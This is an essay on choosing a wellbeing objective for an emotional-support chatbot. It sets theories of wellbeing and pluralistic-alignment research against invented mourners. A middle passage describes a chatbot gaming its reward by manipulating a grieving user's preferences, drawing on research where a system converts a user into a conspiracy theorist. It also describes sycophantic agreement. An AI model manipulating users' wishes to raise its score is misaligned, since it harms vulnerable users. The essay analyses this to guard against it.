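The chatbot offers kinds of help instead of asking her to name a feeling, and it accepts "I don't know" as an answer. It asks again only when she says something has changed, because a question after every message would be tiring. It offers company because some people, including many Asian Americans in the research on social support, find that more helpful than discussing a problem. Because the chatbot gives everyone this option, it doesn't need to know her ethnicity to use the finding.

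If she mentions that her family moved from Manila, the chatbot could ask whether being far from relatives or something else has made the week harder. That lets her decide whether her background is relevant. If she says she wants to die, the chatbot should ask about her safety and direct her to help before it asks what kind of conversation she would like.

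## How plural a wellbeing objective should be

A chatbot can usually find out what kind of evening a mourner wants by asking her, but not whether that evening would be good for her. If she would rather stay sad, the developer needs some view of wellbeing to decide whether the chatbot should help her do that. The developer must also decide whether the same view should apply to every user.

### The main theories of wellbeing

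Philosophers use "wellbeing" for whatever is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is only useful or morally admirable. Most follow Derek Parfit's 1984 division of theories of wellbeing into those about pleasure, desire and objective goods. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes Parfit's definitions but argues for a broader classification.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and how long it lasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* tests this with an oyster that feels one faint pleasure. If the oyster lived long enough, Bentham would have to rank its life above eighty fulfilling human years. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experience they like, so that someone could believe they were writing a great novel when they were not. People who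 refuse to plug in seem to care about more than experience. A companion chatbot raises a milder version of this worry, since its user may feel loved without anyone loving them.

Desire theorists hold that wellbeing is getting what you want. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy for free. If every satisfied desire counted equally, this addiction would be good for the addict. Some desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, and others count only the desires a fully informed person would have. But even informed desires can be odd. John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and most wants to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, and some philosophers accept that doing so would be the best life for her.

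Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that a person might have no interest in a listed good, and that these theorists struggle to say how much each good counts. Desire theorists can weigh goods by how much the person wants them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the question of who should write the list. Some philosophers prefer a hybrid view, on which friendship is good for people only if they want or enjoy it.

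The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum ask what each person is able to do and to be, and call these real opportunities capabilities. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) uses Sen's example of a fasting person and a starving person. Neither is eating, but only the fasting person could choose to eat. She offers her list of capabilities as a theory of basic justice and leaves people to form their own views of the good life.

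### What each theory implies about staying sad

Lena, one of the three invented mourners, wants to stay with her sadness on the evening after the funeral. A hedonist would count every minute of that sadness as bad for her. To the hedonist, her wish may be evidence of what would hurt her least, but it is not itself a reason to let her stay sad. If laughing tonight would leave her feeling disloyal for a week, the sad evening could be the less painful choice.

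For a desire theorist, her wish counts directly, however unpleasant the feeling is. It may not be decisive, because she also wants to sleep, go back to work and stay close to her sister. On the informed version of the theory, it matters whether she would still want to be sad if she knew how she would feel the next morning either way.

An objective list theorist's answer depends on what is on the list. If it includes love, and grief is part of loving someone who has died, cheering Lena up could take something valuable from her, even if she had asked for jokes. If the list includes only health, achievement and happiness, her sadness is probably only bad for her. A hybrid theorist could say that grieving tonight is good for Lena, who wants to, but not for Maya, who doesn't.

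A capability theorist would ask whether Lena could do otherwise. If she could laugh at a film but would rather not, she resembles the person who is fasting. Someone with severe depression may say the same thing but resemble the person who is starving.

None of these theories fully supports the discomfort assumption, because even a hedonist would delay relief that caused more pain later. They don't support the arousal assumption either. Bentham's "intensity" refers to how strong a pleasure is, not how exciting it is, and a deep calm can be more pleasant than mild excitement and last longer.

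A developer can let Lena stay sad and still accept that sadness hurts. Lin (2014), in *Pluralism About Well-Being*, argues that pleasure is not the only basic good, but that every pleasure adds some good to a person's life while they feel it. If pain works the same way, Lena's grief makes her evening worse in one respect even if it is best for her overall. In that case, the chatbot should check from time to time whether she still thinks the grief is worth the pain.

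### Many goods, many measures and many kinds of help

People can agree about what is good and still disagree about how to measure it or provide it. *Well-Being and Pluralism* (Mitchell and Alexandrova, 2020) distinguishes several views called "pluralism". Some pluralists think wellbeing consists of several goods that can't be reduced to one. Others go further and think the word "wellbeing" refers to different things in different contexts. Measurement pluralists want researchers to keep using several measures, because no questionnaire is best in every respect.

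Someone can hold one of these views without the other. A hedonist could use five questionnaires to measure pleasure, and someone who believes in six separate goods could measure them all with a single question about life satisfaction. Adding more scales to a reward therefore doesn't mean that it promotes more than one good. If all the scales rise when people are cheerful, a system that optimizes the reward is still optimizing only for cheerfulness.

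Mitchell and Alexandrova are particularly worried about the dominance of life satisfaction. Its defenders call it democratic because people apply their own values when they answer. Mitchell and Alexandrova reply that a rating doesn't let people say what wellbeing means to them, or reject the idea that a life is something to be satisfied with, like a product.

The same standard can also require different help for different people. Nussbaum's *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* discusses Sen's example of a wheelchair user, who needs more resources than other people to get around equally well.

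Much of the cultural difference between wanting excitement and wanting calm may concern only the kind of help people need. Maya's ideal is (0.5, 0.5) and Jonas's is (0.5, −0.5), so they want equally pleasant feelings at different levels of arousal. A hedonist could reply to them differently and still hold that pleasure is the only good. Lena's case is harder because her ideal, (−0.2, −0.3), is slightly unpleasant, unless she expects a sad evening to bring relief later.

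### Forms of pluralism in AI alignment

AI researchers have mostly studied pluralism about opinions and values, not feelings. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three forms:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies the public considers acceptable.
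- A steerable model faithfully adopts a particular value or perspective when someone specifies it.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

In the funeral case, a chatbot that offers to talk about the dead man, provide a distraction or keep the mourner company uses a short form of Overton pluralism. It is steerable if it then does what she chooses. A distributional chatbot would work out what share of mourners want each kind of help and give replies in those proportions, so the kind of help any one mourner received would be random.

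Distributional pluralism is more useful for building the simulated people used to train a chatbot. If the simulated mourners all want to be cheered up, the chatbot will learn to cheer everyone up.

Each form has limits. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and presenting weak answers alongside strong ones can create a false balance. Steering a model toward a broadly defined group can produce stereotypes. Matching a population also reproduces its harmful opinions, and it is unclear which population a model with users everywhere should match. Sorensen and colleagues also report evidence that standard alignment training makes models less distributionally pluralistic, and they point out that it fits models to an average preference and treats disagreement as noise.

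Later researchers have built some of these systems. One design, Modular Pluralism, combines answers from several models that each represent a community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to give several perspectives. Efforts to match a population's answers are rarer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many researchers have measured the mismatch but few have tried to correct it.

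Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that anyone who claims pluralism must also specify whose preferences count. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a real group of people to compare the model with. None of the four on Overton pluralism divided its population by country or social group.

### One target for everyone

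The simplest design gives every user the same target. For each policy, the table adds up how far Maya, Jonas and Lena end up from how they want to feel.

| Policy | Total distance from the three ideals |
|---|---|
| Cheer everyone up | 2.10 |
| Choose a reply at random for each person | 1.85 (on average) |
| Keep everyone company in grief | 1.79 |
| Soothe everyone | 1.66 |
| Give each person the reply that fits | 0.32 |

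Soothing is the best single reply, but it doesn't fully suit anyone. Even Jonas, who benefits most from it, ends up 0.22 from his ideal. The random policy, which is the distributional lottery, does worse than soothing everyone.

Even if the chatbot could produce any feeling, a single reply that gave everyone the same one would hardly help. The point with the smallest total distance from the three ideals is about (0.25, −0.21), a mildly pleasant and fairly quiet feeling. The total is still 1.59, and everyone is at least 0.38 from their ideal. Jonas is worse off than if the chatbot had soothed him, because the compromise is farther from his ideal and closer to the other two.

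A universalist can accept these figures and still make a good case for one target. Every group in the pooled survey data wanted far more pleasant than unpleasant feeling, and the differences between groups were small by comparison. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) similarly describes disagreement about the nature of wellbeing as relatively narrow. People who keep a painful feeling often have reasons that people everywhere recognize, such as loyalty to someone who has died or the need to prepare for something difficult.

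There is also a moral argument for a common standard. A company that believed some group minded suffering less might give that group less help and call this respect for culture. A common standard lets outsiders object. It is also easier to test, and it doesn't require the company to collect private information about its users.

These arguments establish that people agree about the general direction, but they don't settle how much pleasant feeling people want or when. The surveys ask about a typical week, so they don't capture what people want to feel in an unusual one, such as the week of a funeral. Someone who wanted to be sad for one week a year and happy for the rest would want to be happy 98% of the time, which fits the universalist's evidence. Yet a chatbot that cheered her up during the sad week would fail her when she most needed it to understand.

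A universalist can reply that the target should be pleasant feeling in general, with room for sadness when it fits. This is a better target, but a chatbot can't apply it without finding out what fits the person it is talking to at the time, so in practice the target would still vary from person to person.

### A target for each culture

Giving each culture its own target may seem a natural compromise. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes fitting models to particular cultures as a popular use of steerable pluralism.

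In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether telling a model which country to answer for brings its answers closer to that country's values. They told OpenAI's models to answer ten survey questions as an average person from each of 107 countries and territories, then compared the answers with those of real people on a two-dimensional map of values. For GPT-4o, the instruction reduced the average distance between the model's answers and real people's from 2.42 to 1.57 and improved the match for 71% of places. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland.

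The questions were about topics such as respect for authority, so the results don't show whether the same instruction would improve emotional support. Tao and colleagues also compared averages, so a model could match Jordan's average perfectly and still misrepresent most Jordanians.

Even accurate cultural targets may change nothing. Suppose that in one culture 40% of mourners are like Maya, 30% like Jonas and 30% like Lena, while in another the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%. The cultures differ a lot, since people like Maya are twice as common in the first. The table shows the average distance for each reply.

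| Reply | First culture | Second culture |
|---|---|---|
| Cheering up | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Soothing | **0.59** | **0.48** |
| Keeping company | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Soothing is the best single reply in both cultures, so a developer who learned these shares would treat the two alike. If the chatbot's reply were based on what each person wanted, the average distance would fall to about 0.11 in both.

Setting a wellbeing target for a culture also gives power to whoever describes that culture. Suppose a company asks community leaders how a widow should grieve, and they say she should mourn for a year. The leaders may be older men who will never be widows. A chatbot that followed their advice would discourage a widow who wanted to laugh after a month, in the name of respecting her culture. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can reproduce a country's dominant norm without reflecting substantial disagreement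 about it.

Surveying everyone is better than asking leaders, but an average can hide serious mistakes. An example from Wu and Bodhwani applies here. Suppose a community has equal numbers of older and younger widows, and 80% of the older ones and 20% of the younger ones want to mourn for a year. A model that reversed the two figures would get the overall share right, at 50%, but would be badly wrong about both groups. Modular Pluralism could make a similar mistake, because it assumes that each community's model represents that community well. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* calls this assumption strong and difficult to test.

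Some people want guidance from their tradition. A widow may find a fixed year of mourning a relief because it spares her from deciding when to stop, and she can ask the chatbot for that guidance. Knowing about her culture can widen what the chatbot offers, for example by helping it understand a particular mourning ritual, but the chatbot can't tell from her culture which offer she will accept.

### A target for each person

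Fitting the reply to each person gives the lowest total in the funeral case, 0.32. Developers can do this by having the chatbot ask the user, or by training a personal reward model on that user's choices. But this design relies entirely on what people want, and bad treatment may have produced those wants.

Sen criticized measures of satisfaction because women who live with second-class status often adjust their preferences to it, so they may report being satisfied with very little. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is about the same problem. Ideal affect could adapt in the same way. Suppose a woman's husband gets angry whenever she makes plans, and she has come to want nothing but a quiet evening. A chatbot scored on how closely her feelings match the ones she wants would get a nearly perfect score by soothing her every night.

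Nussbaum concludes that people have some basic entitlements whatever they prefer. On this view, the chatbot should soothe the woman if she wants that, but also make sure she knows where she could get help and that other people would take her situation seriously. It doesn't need to persuade her to want excitement.

Being suspicious of other people's preferences can be disrespectful. An American researcher may see a modest wish for calm as a sign of hardship and a wish for excitement as natural, although Americans may have adapted to employers who reward enthusiasm. Elster distinguished unconscious adaptation from deliberately training oneself to want different things, as Buddhists and Stoics do. Researchers can't distinguish the two from a mood rating. Asking what a person could realistically have chosen instead is more helpful.

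The chatbot might also change what people want, because a system that reduces the distance between a person's feelings and their ideal can do so by moving either one. Suppose Jonas uses the chatbot every evening for a month. If it soothes him, he ends each evening 0.22 from his ideal, which adds up to 6.7 over 30 evenings. Now suppose it cheers him up for three evenings while telling him that his father would have wanted him to laugh, and from then on Jonas wants exactly the mood that cheering up produces. He ends the first three evenings about 1.00 from his ideal and the rest at his ideal, for a total of 3.0. From the fourteenth evening on, his running total is lower than it would have been if the chatbot had soothed him.

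*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem in general. In one of its examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first step scores −100 because Bob doesn't want this, but each later step scores +100 because by then he does. A system that plans at least three steps ahead and scores each step by what Bob wants at the time will always convert him.

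Scoring everything by the person's original wishes creates the opposite problem. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. If the chatbot's reward never changes, it may keep encouraging those thoughts even though Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, if Jonas, after a fortnight without any pressure, began to want livelier evenings, a fixed target would make the chatbot keep soothing him.

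The researchers compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and found problems with all of them. Some left the system with an incentive to influence people in harmful ways, while others made it so cautious that it often could do nothing. One of their own proposals permits an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system. This would protect Bob, but it would also rule out most help for anyone whose earlier and later selves disagree.

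Developers can still reduce the incentive by asking people at the start of an evening how they want to feel by the end, and scoring only that evening against the answer. A later change in Jonas's wishes then can't make up for three bad evenings now. Carroll and colleagues warn that short horizons don't remove every incentive, since clickbait works within a single step. Developers should therefore compare changes in users' ideals with changes in the ideals of similar people who don't use the chatbot. The concern is realistic, because a month of AI use seems to shift whom people would choose to confide in.

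Influence isn't always wrong. Meditation classes can make people value calm more, and a good therapist may help a client stop wanting to punish himself. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "consented guidance", in which people authorize a system to help them live up to their own deeper goals, from guidance that someone else imposes. Jonas's case differs from that of someone who signs up for a meditation course, because he never agreed to become livelier.

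A personal target can also lead a chatbot to repeat a user's views back to them. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can represent many views across a population while simply agreeing with each user. Such a chatbot might tell Lena every night for a year that she is right to stay home and be sad, without ever mentioning that her sister misses her.

### A shared minimum with plural aims above it

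The last design sets a minimum for everyone of safety, relief of severe suffering, and freedom to refuse. Beyond that, the chatbot follows what each person wants, whether that is excitement, calm, some sadness or, for a Buddhist, training in equanimity.

This structure resembles Nussbaum's theory of justice. She argues that governments should bring everyone above a threshold of real opportunity, giving more help to people who need more to reach it. Governments should promote capabilities without making people use them. On this model, the chatbot owes people access to relief, but it can't guarantee that they will feel better and shouldn't insist that they try.

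In training, a reply must meet the minimum before the developer compares how well it fits. Suppose a fourth mourner, Otto, believes he deserves to suffer and wants to feel as bad as (−0.9, −0.6). A reply that agrees with him might leave him at (−0.8, −0.5), only 0.14 from his ideal, while keeping him company would leave him at (−0.2, −0.3), a distance of 0.76. A chatbot with a purely personal target would agree that he deserves to suffer. The minimum rules out that reply because it deepens severe suffering, so the chatbot keeps him company and offers to help him find treatment. The minimum doesn't affect Lena's evening, because the mild sadness she has chosen is above it.

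The condition has to hold for each user separately, because an average limit on distress could hide serious harm to Otto.

Otto and Lena can be hard to tell apart. A chatbot could mistake depression for a cultural acceptance of sadness and leave an ill person without help, or it could mistake ordinary grief for illness. Suppose 1,000 mourners say they want to stay sad, and 100 of them have depression. A short set of questions detects 80 of these but also flags 180 of the other 900. Of the 260 people flagged, 80, or 31%, have depression. A flag is enough reason to ask more questions and mention professional help, but not to override what all 260 people say they want.

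The chatbot can ask whether the person is still able to enjoy anything, how long the sadness has lasted, and whether they could stop being sad for an hour if they wanted to. The last question draws on Sen's distinction between choosing to fast and starving, although depressed people may misjudge what they could do. The chatbot should ask these questions whatever the person's culture. If it skipped them for people from groups that accept sadness more readily, it would miss more illness in those groups.

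Parts of the minimum can conflict. If Otto refuses all help, respecting his choice may harm his health. The philosopher Richard Arneson has argued that governments should sometimes push people into healthier lives. Nussbaum disagrees because she values choice highly. The case for persisting is much stronger when someone's life is in immediate danger than when they are having a miserable month. In an emergency, the chatbot should keep directing Otto to help even if he has asked it to stop. Otherwise it should offer help, accept his refusal and offer again another day.

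*Role of Emotions in the Capabilities Approach* cites critics who have called Nussbaum's list Aristotelian essentialism, meaning that it rests on one contestable idea of human nature. A shared minimum for AI is open to the same complaint, because some religious ascetics seek out severe pain and some families think a relative should never refuse their care. Nussbaum treats her list as open to revision, and a company could do the same by publishing its minimum and letting users and their communities challenge it.

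A short minimum gives critics less to object to than a full account of the good life would. Because it includes the freedom to refuse, it also protects people who reject the rest of it, such as an ascetic who turns down relief. But it disadvantages families that want to decide for an adult relative. Favoring the individual in this way is a moral judgement, and a developer who adopts the minimum should say so instead of presenting it as neutral.
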